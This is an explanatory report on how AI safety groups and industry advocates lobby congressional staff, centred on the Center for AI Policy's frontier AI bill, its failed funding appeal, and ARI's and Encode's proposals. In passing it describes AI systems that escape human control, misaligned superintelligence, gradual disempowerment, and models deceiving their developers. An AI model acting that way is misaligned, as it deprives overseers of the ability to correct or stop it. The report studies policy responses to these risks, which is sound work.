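# Competing messages to Congress about AI risk from safety groups and industry-aligned advocates

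## How does a congressional office learn about AI risk?

Since 2023, two loose camps have competed for Congress's attention on artificial intelligence. AI safety groups have told members and their staff that the most advanced systems could cause catastrophes or escape human control, and most of these groups have asked for binding rules. Trade associations, venture capital firms and many technology companies have answered that such rules would slow American developers and help China catch up. Members hear some of these arguments in person, but many more go to their aides, who decide which to pass on.

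Three terms recur in the dispute. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters here because states have passed AI laws while Congress has mostly debated them.

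The organisations that appear most often on the safety side are these:

- The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco research charity, and its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does the lobbying.
- The Center for AI Policy was a Washington advocacy group that pressed for a binding federal safety law for frontier AI.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, under the former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies on frontier risk along with a wider set of AI questions.
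- Encode began in 2020 as a student movement and works on AI's harms to young people as well as on catastrophic risk.

And on the industry side:

- NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies, among them Google, Meta and Amazon, that also sues states over their technology laws.
- The Software Alliance is a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM.
- Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and lobbies in its own name.
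- Leading the Future is a political committee that started in 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

### Who does what in an office

Every member of Congress has a personal office and wide discretion over how to run it. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research agency, reports in *Congressional Staff* (2012) that a House member may employ at most 18 permanent staff, split between Washington and the home district. Senators have a budget instead of a headcount limit.

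The chief of staff, the member's most senior aide, manages the office and advises on strategy. Under the chief, the legislative director leads the policy team and briefs the member. Legislative assistants divide the policy subjects among themselves. They draft bills and amendments, write memos and talking points, and meet advocacy groups. Legislative correspondents, usually entry-level staff, answer constituents' mail and track bills. Many offices also have temporary fellows, often paid by an outside organisation, who may know more about a technical subject than anyone else in the office. A fellow or even an intern can have considerable influence on a topic if the member trusts that person on it.

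These descriptions are approximate. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) drew most of them from 1,377 job advertisements for personal offices, which show what members wanted from a new hire but may not match what the hire ends up doing.

An advocate who asks for a meeting will most likely get a legislative assistant. Job advertisements for the position list between one and nine issues, and typically ask for no more than two years of relevant experience on Capitol Hill. A single issue can be broad. An assistant who covers technology may have to follow privacy, broadband, chips and children's online safety as well as AI. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Orpheus and hath), a published conversation about one Center for AI Safety researcher's meetings with staff in 2023, describes an aide with "100 priorities" who had wanted to learn about AI but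 had not found the time.

Committee staff are more specialized than staff in members' personal offices. Each committee has its own aides from each party, who work only on the committee's subjects. In February 2025, for example, the House Financial Services Committee advertised for an experienced securities attorney for its subcommittee on capital markets (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Committee aides also help to draft and introduce legislation, according to SGIM's *The Role of Congressional Staff* (2024), a doctors' association's lobbying guide for its members. Since most bills have to get through a committee before a floor vote, an hour with the right committee counsel can be worth more than a week of visits to personal offices. But the Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* found that House staff had shifted from committees to members'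 personal offices, and so from specialists towards generalists.

Staff can get neutral help from the Congressional Research Service and from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, but many find it insufficient. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important" and 24 percent were "very satisfied" with their access. The survey is old and covers policy in general, but the gap is probably no smaller for frontier AI, where companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and the facts change every few months.

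### How outsiders reach staff

A congressional office learns about AI risk mainly through short meetings, in the office or by video. The visitor explains who they are, says what they want and takes questions. A one-page handout helps because the aide may have to explain the idea to a legislative director later that day, without the visitor there. The researcher in the 2023 meetings started without a handout and printed one halfway through.

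Aides in those meetings also kept asking for draft bill text. A request to "regulate frontier AI" leaves an assistant to work out which agency would be responsible, which companies would be covered, and what the penalty would be. A few pages of statutory language specify these details, and the office can send them to the chamber's professional drafters for revision. Whoever supplies the first draft also chooses the definitions, which in an AI bill can determine whether the law covers five companies or five thousand.

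A staff briefing is like the meeting, but an expert or a panel speaks to aides from many offices. A coalition letter contains little new information about AI. Aides value it for its signatures, which show who will be pleased or angry if the member takes a position.

Hearings are a more formal route, in which a committee invites witnesses to testify and answer questions. A group that isn't invited can submit a statement for the record, which the committee may print with the rest of the hearing. Few members will read the statement, though committee aides might, and the group can later cite it as a public document.

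Constituents' calls and letters show an office that voters care about an issue. Advocacy groups encourage them by giving people a script and a phone number. The most junior staff usually answer the phone, and fewer of them now hold permanent jobs. First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* counted 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and legislative aides in the House in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025, a fall of about 16 percent, while interns took over part of the work. The Fulcrum, covering a Congressional Management Foundation report, describes lawmakers who receive far more messages than they have the resources to answer well. An office that gets a wave of calls about AI may therefore record how many people called but little of what they argued.

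Industry also reaches congressional aides through sponsored trips, which safety groups would struggle to match at the same scale. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that were lobbying for preemption. Some of the aides worked for co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Such a trip gives companies many hours of conversation with aides, compared with perhaps thirty minutes in an office visit, though it does not necessarily persuade them.

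Members can also arrange their own briefings. In November 2026, 19 House Democrats and seven House Republicans announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the caucus would gather developers, independent experts and government officials to brief lawmakers after AI security incidents. In their press release, the founders listed "loss of control over advanced systems", a phrase safety groups use, among their worries.

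### Lobbying as education

Lobbyists on both sides describe this work as teaching. In *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press report published by ABC News, Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at the Software Alliance, said that Congress wanted to learn about AI and called educating it "the primary thing that we do." Varun Krovi, then head of government relations at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the same approach "incredibly powerful". A visitor who offers to answer technical questions without asking for a vote on any bill builds trust with the office, Krovi explained, and can make a request later.

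The groups that teach congressional offices about AI are also trying to influence them. According to the same report, most industry lobbyists wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the country should not copy the European Union's AI Act. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who later became a co-chair of the new caucus, summed up the constant theme as "don't do what the EU has done." Safety groups also choose which material to present, such as how a model might deceive its developers.

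Lobbyists and academics told the reporters that Congress was hearing mostly from people with ties to industry. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, compared the academics' position to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert. Tegmark is not a neutral observer, since he is also president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but lobbying counts are consistent with his account. The watchdog OpenSecrets found 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, nearly three times the number in 2022, and 462 in 2024. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 individual lobbyists in 2025. That figure includes anyone who reported AI as an issue even once, such as lobbyists for hospitals and banks, so it measures how widely the subject has spread but gives little indication of how many people were arguing over frontier risk.

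ABC News also reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because no AI regulation had advanced. This is weak evidence, since most bills in Congress fail with or without a lobbying campaign against them.

### What lobbyists must disclose

The main source of public information about this lobbying is the filings required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The U.S. Code defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one "lobbying contact" for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication with a covered official about legislation, regulation, federal programmes or nominations. Covered officials include members of Congress and every employee of a member, a committee or the leadership, so an email to a legislative correspondent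 about a bill counts as a lobbying contact.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs exceed, or are expected to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 of income from a client. A group with one full-time lobbyist in Washington will easily exceed the first threshold. The 20 percent rule leaves more room to lobby without registering. In one of the guidance's examples, a lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of her client time on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 percent on it but contacts nobody. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so their firm need not register for that client, however much it earns.

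Registered groups file quarterly reports that list the general issue area, the specific issues and any bill numbers, the names of their lobbyists, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and their spending or income to the nearest $10,000. They do not have to name the offices they visited or the aides they met, or file any handouts they gave out. A report can show that NetChoice lobbied the House on a preemption bill, but not what its lobbyists told an assistant in a particular office. That information has to come from the group's own publications or from someone's account of the meeting, and participants have reasons to remember their meetings as successful.

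A good deal of persuasion also falls outside the definition of a contact:

- testimony and statements for a hearing record
- articles, speeches and other published material
- written answers to an official's request for specific information
- a bare request for a meeting

Education can be hard to distinguish from lobbying. A session that only explains how language models work, without discussing law or policy, may not be a lobbying contact. But if a registered group holds the session to prepare for a later request, the time and cost count as lobbying activity. The distinction depends heavily on intent, which outsiders cannot easily check.

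The standard method of reporting lobbying expenses also leaves out money spent on mobilising constituents. If a company hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to call Congress, the reported total includes the cost of the plan but not the advertising. Some organisations may choose to report under tax-law definitions instead, and their totals must include grassroots and state lobbying. Two groups' totals are therefore not always comparable.

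Most donors also go undisclosed. A registrant has to name another organisation only if it gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the registrant's lobbying and actively helps plan or direct it. The registrant need not name a funder that only gives money or a company that only pays dues. This exemption covers foundations that fund safety groups as well as technology companies that fund trade associations.

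The reports that groups do file seem fairly reliable. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) checked a sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of all such reports. It also estimated that about 22 percent may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job, such as a congressional staff job. The law does not require GAO to look for groups that should have registered but didn't.

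### Four kinds of organisation

A group's legal form determines how much it may lobby, whether it may take part in elections and whether the public learns who funds it.

| Kind | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | No cap | Some, if it is not the main activity | Need not publish members' dues |
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | A limited part of its work | May not support or oppose candidates | Need not name them publicly |
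| 501(c)(4) | No cap, if it serves the group's purpose | Some, if it is not the main activity | Need not name them publicly |
| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited spending, without coordination with candidates | Must name them to the Federal Election Commission |

A trade association works for its member companies and can take a position in its own name that a member would rather not defend alone. A charity can offer donors a tax deduction, which makes it the easiest of the four to fund, but it can do only a limited amount of lobbying, so groups often pair one with a 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. Nonpartisan research and analysis generally do not count towards the lobbying limit. A super PAC does not need to visit congressional offices, because its advertisements for or against candidates give members an electoral reason to think about AI. It must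 disclose its donors, but if one of them is a 501(c)(4), the public list may show only the nonprofit's name.

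## What did the Center for AI Policy ask Congress to do?

The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4), asked Congress to pass a law barring companies from releasing a frontier AI system until outside auditors had examined it and a government office had approved its release. The group lasted about two years. Much of the public record of its dealings with Congress comes from an appeal for donations that its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published in May 2025, when the group was about to run out of money.

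Four volunteers with no political experience started the group in June 2023. It made its first professional hires that winter, and soon afterwards much of the original team left for other projects. Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator who had joined as legislative director, ended up managing the staff, drafting the group's bill and writing its grant applications. The group did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025. Later recruits included a former legislative director to John Mica, a Florida Republican, and a former technology adviser to Anna Eshoo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, but the group had only two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

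### Three dangers

Green-Lowe named three dangers that worried the group most: bioweapons, intelligence explosions and gradual disempowerment.

The Center for AI Policy worried that AI could give terrorists the expertise they lack to make bioweapons. In Green-Lowe's example, someone uses an AI system to design a dangerous protein sequence, then pays a laboratory to post the genetic material to a throwaway address. The group therefore endorsed the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on developing identity checks for buyers of synthetic DNA. According to Green-Lowe, no other organisation was listed as endorsing the bill.

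An intelligence explosion would begin when AI systems became good enough at AI research to build better successors, which could then build even better ones. Capabilities might rise faster than anyone could test them and lead to superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a system were misaligned, with goals that conflicted with people's, it might be impossible to stop.

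Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human control that happens without any sudden event. Businesses and governments hand over jobs and decisions to AI one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until people have no practical way to take control back. A list of publications from the Center for AI Policy includes a February 2025 opinion piece that treated AI-themed Super Bowl advertisements as a first step towards gradual disempowerment, a connection that a busy aide might reasonably find far-fetched.

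The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation*, a web page for congressional offices, had a slightly different list of risks, which included the possibility that AI could upset the international order and lead to all-out war. The page also acknowledged job losses, bias and invasions of privacy, but said the group's expertise was in risks that could kill millions of people or bring down civilization.

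### What the bill would do

The Center for AI Policy had more bill text to offer congressional aides than most safety groups did. By March 2024 it had made public its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which it presented as matching one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had consulted government offices, nonprofits and AI labs about the risks. The Center formally launched the bill in April 2024, and a rewritten version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, followed a year later.

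The main part of the 2025 version is mandatory private audits. As the Center for AI Policy (2025) described it, an independent auditor would check whether a developer's safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit. The office could demand more safeguards before granting a permit to deploy the system, or refuse the permit.

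Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but Green-Lowe argued that these evaluators have little bargaining power. The company doesn't have to give them access, so it can offer them an early prototype and not much time. A legal requirement would make evaluators harder to ignore, but it could also give developers who choose and pay their own auditors an incentive to look for lenient ones. The federal office is supposed to catch bad audits, which is why the bill gave it special powers to recruit technical staff and pay them above normal government salaries.

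The liability rules were meant to cover dangers that the auditors and the government missed. Under joint and several liability, any party that contributed to a harm can be required to pay for all of it. If a large developer's model and a tiny company's plug-in together caused a disaster, the victims could collect full damages from the developer, even if the tiny company had no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, but groups of private plaintiffs could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages.

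That threshold greatly narrows the private right to sue. An AI-assisted attack that cost its victims $300 million would not qualify. It also means that many of the companies sued could not pay, and a company already facing bankruptcy has little extra reason to prevent the damage from doubling. Green-Lowe argued for liability because companies know things about their own systems that regulators never will, and the risk of a lawsuit gives them a reason to use this knowledge. This argument seems right for the richest developers but weaker for the rest.

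The bill would also have required the largest data centers to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check who their customers were. Wholesalers who sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have had to report the sales. Green-Lowe wrote that the government had no list of the country's data centers and could not easily find out who was building new ones. The reports would have helped officials see who was accumulating computing power and what they planned to do with it.

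Finally, the government would have emergency powers to act when an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. Green-Lowe meant these powers for threats from a rogue system or a reckless developer that would take days or weeks to unfold. He accepted that they would be useless against an intelligence explosion that ended before officials could respond, and unnecessary when changes were slow enough for ordinary legislation. Without rules written in advance, he argued, officials might hesitate too long, or panic and nationalise the whole industry over a minor threat.

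### How the 2025 version differed

Green-Lowe described the rewrite as more "Republican-friendly", with more work for private auditors and less for a federal bureaucracy. The changes were substantial.

| | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Four tiers of concern, with checks starting at 10^24 operations in the final training run | The largest general-purpose systems, with an exemption for developers who spend less than $1 billion on training |
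| Permits | Separate ones for hardware, training, possession of model weights, and deployment | Deployment, after a private audit |
| Who judges safety | Panels of three officials, with help from private evaluators | Private auditors, whose work a federal office reviews |
| Chips | A registry of high-performance AI hardware | Reports from wholesalers who sell at least 100 chips in a quarter |

The $1 billion in training spending in the table is separate from the $1 billion in damage that private plaintiffs would have to show. The new exemption probably limited the bill to a handful of companies, and it gave the Center a good answer to the charge that the bill would crush small firms.

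The most detailed public account of the bill's 2024 version is blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause review, *RTFB*. A developer whose system reached the medium tier would have to register its training plan, test the system every month, and stop training if it scored 80 percent on certain benchmarks. Beyond that point, the developer would need permits. Officials would score each application partly on the applicant's reputation and abilities. The review was broadly favorable, but Mowshowitz worried that a company could spend heavily on a system without knowing what would get it approved, and that officials might use their discretion to shut out newcomers or people they disliked.

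Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, was much harsher. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, he called the 2024 bill "shocking in its authoritarianism". He wrote that it would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons, make open-source projects identify all their users, and let one official shut down the frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that all of this was misleading. He said the bill exempted weather models, treated open-source projects fairly and charged them no application fee, and ended the official's emergency powers after two months unless the president approved them.

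Both men seem to have exaggerated. In thezvi's reading, developers of weather models and other specialized systems could use a fast-track form of under two pages, which is far less than full regulation but not quite an exemption. Chilson had the stronger argument on open-source models. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a copy of the same review with readers' comments, pointed out that once anyone can download and alter a model, its developer can no longer trace its users, monitor it or switch it off. The bill's deployment criteria included all three abilities, so a powerful open model would fail most of the criteria, with or without a fee. Even two months is a long time for one appointed official to hold emergency power to halt an industry.

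Chilson objected most strongly to the bill's limits on Congress and the courts. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency may not reissue a rule that Congress has rejected in substantially the same form. The 2024 bill would have let the new agency treat a rule as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. The bill also made rules harder to loosen than to tighten. Even thezvi wanted the 20 percent clause removed. One commenter counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal legislation and thought that trying them all at once would almost certainly do more harm than good. An acquaintance of thezvi's with political campaign experience thought the drafting very professional and objected mainly to creating a new agency when an existing one could have done the work.

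The move to private auditors answered some of these criticisms, but the version written to suit Republicans was probably weaker against an intelligence explosion, one of the three dangers the Center warned about. The 2024 bill required a permit for training as well as deployment, while this version required one only for deployment. A deployment permit would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion that began inside a company, in a system it had not released, although the emergency powers might still have applied.

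### Meetings, panels and a demonstration day

In the appeal, Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events, 46 media appearances, 122 blog posts and 14 research papers. These figures show that the staff were busy but not that anyone changed their mind. The group reported them itself while asking for money, and federal lobbying reports cannot confirm the number of meetings.

Green-Lowe wrote that the group met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with its total of 406 meetings. Over the group's roughly eight quarters, that averages about 50 meetings a quarter, while Congress has 535 members' offices plus all the committees. Either the pace had risen steeply by 2025, or "most of the people" meant a fairly small circle of aides who followed AI closely. Such aides were probably the right people to meet,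 and Green-Lowe reported that the group often saw legislative directors and committee counsels.

The Center held panels and happy hours mainly to meet new staff. The panels covered subjects that aides already cared about, such as AI and music or AI and education, and the Center also used them to raise the larger dangers. Aides often asked what some other organisation thought of the bill, so the Center stayed in touch with record companies, open-source developers and others who disagreed with it, and could answer accurately.

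The Center for AI Policy's most ambitious event was a demonstration day on 24 February 2025 in the Rayburn House Office Building, where teams from 14 universities showed aides what current AI systems could do. According to its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, visitors tried tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented drone deployments. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour.

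The press release described the exhibitors as leading AI research groups. In the appeal three months later, Green-Lowe called them university AI safety teams and counted the day as the center's first in-person grassroots event. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the first makes the exhibitors sound like neutral experts and the second like campaigners. A demonstration is useful for making a risk concrete to someone who has only read about it, but much less useful for showing how likely the risk is, because turning a virus design on a laptop into a weapon still takes several difficult steps.

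### The answer on China

In his appeal, Green-Lowe also replied to common objections. The most important for congressional offices was that safety rules would hand the future to China, and his three replies to it differed considerably in strength.

The first was diplomatic. The Center supported binding international agreements, and Green-Lowe thought the United States could negotiate these more easily if it had shown that it took safety seriously at home. This is plausible, but the bill did little to bring about an agreement. A commenter on thezvi's review asked where the plan for diplomacy was, and argued that if the danger of extinction was real, one country's law would not remove it.

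The second reply was that the bill would widen the American lead over China. Green-Lowe argued that much Chinese progress came from copying American work, so better security and customer checks at data centers would slow China more than audits would slow the United States. He gave no figures for either effect. Data-center security would make it harder to steal a model or secretly rent chips, but it would not stop Chinese engineers from reading published research or studying a public chatbot's answers. Congress could also pass the security rules without the audits, and an aide who cared only about the lead over China would have good reason to prefer that.

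The third reply was a small piece of decision theory, with three propositions:

- A: China is behaving responsibly and will avoid building misaligned superintelligence, whatever the United States does.
- B: A reckless race to superintelligence would still produce an AI that shares its creators' values.
- C: China is so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would let it win.

Green-Lowe argued that if A is true, the United States also gains from being careful, because its own recklessness could ruin everyone. Being careful would lose it the race only if B and C are both true. The delay matters only if C is true, and winning is worth something only if B is true, since a misaligned superintelligence would serve neither country. He thought the moderate chance of A outweighed the very small chance that B and C are both true.

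Suppose, using made-up numbers, that A has a 30 percent chance, B 10 percent and C 5 percent, all independent. Caution would then lose the race in 0.5 percent of cases (10 percent of 5 percent), but it could prevent a disaster in the 27 percent of cases (30 percent of 90 percent) where China acts responsibly and American recklessness would have ended badly. With these numbers, caution is clearly the better choice, even if the audits catch only some of the problems.

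An aide who expects engineers to make AI safe in the normal course of their work, and who has heard that China is very close behind, might put B at 80 percent and C at 30. Caution would then lose the race in 24 percent of cases and could prevent a disaster in only 6 percent. If a Chinese victory and a misaligned superintelligence are about equally bad, the aide should reject the bill. Someone who thinks human extinction is much worse than losing to China might still support it.

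So the argument depends almost entirely on B, which the two camps already dispute. It works well for people who accept that hastily built superintelligence would probably be misaligned, but it gives the others no reason to change their minds, and they are the ones most likely to bring up China. Three weeks is also an optimistic assumption, since the 2024 bill gave its panels 60 days to decide on an application, before any appeal. And the argument covers only a race to superintelligence. China could also gain from a delay to ordinary commercial or military AI, whether or not B is true.

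### A pause, and a slow Congress

Some supporters asked why the Center did not demand a ban or a pause. Green-Lowe agreed that a global halt would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enforce it. But staff responded to talk of one with "blank stares", and he preferred some progress on a weaker policy to none on a stronger one. He also argued that the bill would make a later pause possible. A government that wanted to stop AI development tomorrow would first have to find the chips and hire people who understood them, which could take months. This may well be true, but the argument could also hurt the bill in a congressional office, because a critic could fairly describe the reporting rules as groundwork for the pause that the Center said it was not asking for.

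Others wondered why the group didn't concentrate on bills that were more likely to pass, such as funding for voluntary safety standards. The Center endorsed about a dozen such bills, but Green-Lowe thought they would pass without much help once Congress turned its attention to AI, and that other groups were better placed to promote them. He also expected voluntary standards to fail, because a single company that ignored them could build something dangerous while its competitors held back.

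He did not expect Congress to pass the Center's bill soon. The plan was to make the proposals familiar to staff and then wait until a mass movement or a disaster made lawmakers want to act. He compared this to the passage of the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. In his view, safety advocates had already wasted one such chance in the spring of 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI and they had no bill to offer.

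This is a reasonable theory of how Congress works, but it is a difficult plan for a small nonprofit. The group has to keep operating until the crisis comes, and in the meantime it has few results to show its donors.

### What the group achieved, by its own account

Green-Lowe's main claim of influence was that three congressional offices had accepted the Center's edits to their AI bills. He gave examples of the kind of edit, such as giving a safety office more power or keeping its officials financially independent. He did not name the offices because doing so would have broken Washington's confidentiality norms. That is a fair reason, but without the names, outsiders cannot check whether the edits were important or whether someone else had also suggested them.

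None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024 and passed very little. That is only a partial explanation because, as he noted elsewhere in the appeal, Congress has to pass defense and government funding bills every year, and members often attach smaller measures to them. The Center had submitted 15 proposals for the next round of those bills when its money ran out.

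The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists the Center for AI Policy among 11 supporters of a bill to create a federal center for AI research and safety evaluation. The committee approved the bill that September. The listing shows that the committee welcomed the Center's support, but it is little evidence of influence, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Center wanted Congress to regulate, also backed the bill. The Center's own 2024 bill still had no congressional sponsor when Chilson attacked it that summer.

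### Why the money ran out

In 2024 the Center could raise money faster than it could hire. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half, while its ten staff cost at least $1.6 million a year. By May it had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month.

Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned the group down or not replied, including Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. They offered him no specific criticism of the work. Some said they had found more promising things to fund, or no longer believed politics was an effective route to AI safety. Others had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding.

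Readers of the appeal suggested other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, thought press coverage of safety groups' donors might have scared some donors off. Another suspected that big funders with money or friends in AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had affected the Center. But at least one such funder, the early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, had given the Center money.

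It's unclear why the eight funders declined. Funders rarely criticize a group in public, so they may have known of real weaknesses without saying so. They may also have listened to the same few people. The bill's critics had raised serious problems with the 2024 draft, but Green-Lowe did not report that any funder mentioned them.

The appeal did not raise enough to keep the staff. The Center for AI Policy kept its legal status and turned its website into an archive, where it asks for donations to revive the group and offers free advice on draft bills.

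Some of the same ideas have since returned to Congress. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes government-licensed private verifiers. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the responsible cabinet secretary, who could consider an emergency order. The bill closely resembles the Center's, but this is weak evidence of influence because others also supported private audits. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, was already calling for them in 2024.

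## How did Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode present frontier risk?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode began with smaller requests than the Center for AI Policy, which wanted aides to accept both its view of the danger and a new federal office to address it. A congressional office could support ARI's and Encode's requests without deciding whether AI might end civilization. ARI's requests were mostly about government expertise and technical standards, while Encode's were about deepfakes, children's safety and whistleblowers. By the summer of 2026, both groups also wanted binding federal rules for frontier AI, and ARI's proposal was in some respects stricter than the Center's.

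### ARI's borrowed rules

Brad Carson and technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, according to the group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Carson, a Democrat, had concluded as Under Secretary of the Army that AI would transform warfare. Because of ChatGPT, he then became convinced that Congress also needed outside advice on how AI would affect civilians.

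At its launch in March 2024, ARI argued that Congress could adapt rules it had already written for other risky industries. According to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI*, the group took two ideas from finance: a board to oversee AI auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies, and "know your customer" checks to limit who could rent American cloud computing to train AI. It also proposed a group of democracies that would coordinate their AI supply chains, an idea modeled on nuclear power, and a database of AI incidents, modeled on cybersecurity.

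This was a good pitch for a congressional office, since an aide who has never seen an AI evaluation may well have worked on banking law. But the comparison with accounting is weaker than it sounds, because when Congress created the accounting board in 2002, auditors already had decades of rules to check companies against. In 2024 frontier AI had no comparable set of rules, and an oversight board would have had few auditors to oversee.

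Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ten Principles for AI Policy* gives the reasoning behind the requests. The first principle is that policymakers should suspend judgment about how fast AI will advance and choose policies that would work in many scenarios, from stagnation to "hypergrowth". The second is to build "regulatory muscle", meaning the people, institutions, processes and laws that government would need if the risks grew. ARI thought the best way to start was by addressing current harms such as deepfakes, algorithmic bias and security risks. The other eight are to keep America's lead, bring AI expertise into government, resist capture by industry, match rules to risks, move quickly, counteract market concentration, soften the effects of job losses and use AI responsibly in government.

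An industry lobbyist could agree with much of this. ARI preferred voluntary measures, such as government purchasing and standards, to mandates where possible. It also used a form of the patchwork argument, the claim that differing state AI laws make compliance too costly, but as a reason for Congress to regulate sooner. None of the ten principles mentions extinction, misalignment or loss of control.

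### Letters that almost anyone could sign

ARI's early letters to Congress asked for money and legal authority for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. On 23 April 2024, ARI, the Software Alliance, the Center for AI Safety and two other groups asked congressional appropriators to meet NIST's $48 million request for its research account. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), which also led the letter, counted more than 80 signers. They included Encode, OpenAI, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is among the most pessimistic organisations working on AI.

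On 21 October 2024, the technology trade association ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) asked the four party leaders in Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute, a new testing body within NIST, before the end of the year. More than 60 organizations signed the letter, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Encode and the Center for AI Policy. The signatories appealed to innovation, competitiveness and national security, and warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules. They asked for safety tests before deployment but did not describe what the tests might find.

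The requests would have imposed no new duty on the companies that signed. Congress did not authorize the institute that year. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Our Priorities* still asks Congress to strengthen it and put it into law.

### Mandatory vetting

ARI's requests became much more demanding in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and reports followed that the White House might screen frontier models before release. In an 11 May letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) welcomed the idea and set out how the screening should work.

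It would apply to a developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, or that trained frontier models and earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count together, so a developer could not avoid coverage by splitting itself up. ARI chose to cover developers instead of individual models because a model's abilities depend partly on the software and computing around it. A threshold based only on the model could soon be out of date. Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters that California already used a similar threshold for safety reporting.

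CAISI would develop the tests and help carry them out, possibly with the Energy Department's national laboratories. ARI wanted three steps to make the system enforceable at once:

- CAISI and NIST would write the evaluation methods and disclosure formats.
- A developer would have to complete the evaluation and get a green light for release to qualify for federal contracts.
- Developers would have to report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense.

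Congress would then create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could fine companies and refer serious violations to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission.

Under the immediate system, a developer that sold nothing to the government could have released a model without approval until Congress acted, though it would still have had to file the reports. Most large developers want government business, so the contract condition might have worked fairly well anyway.

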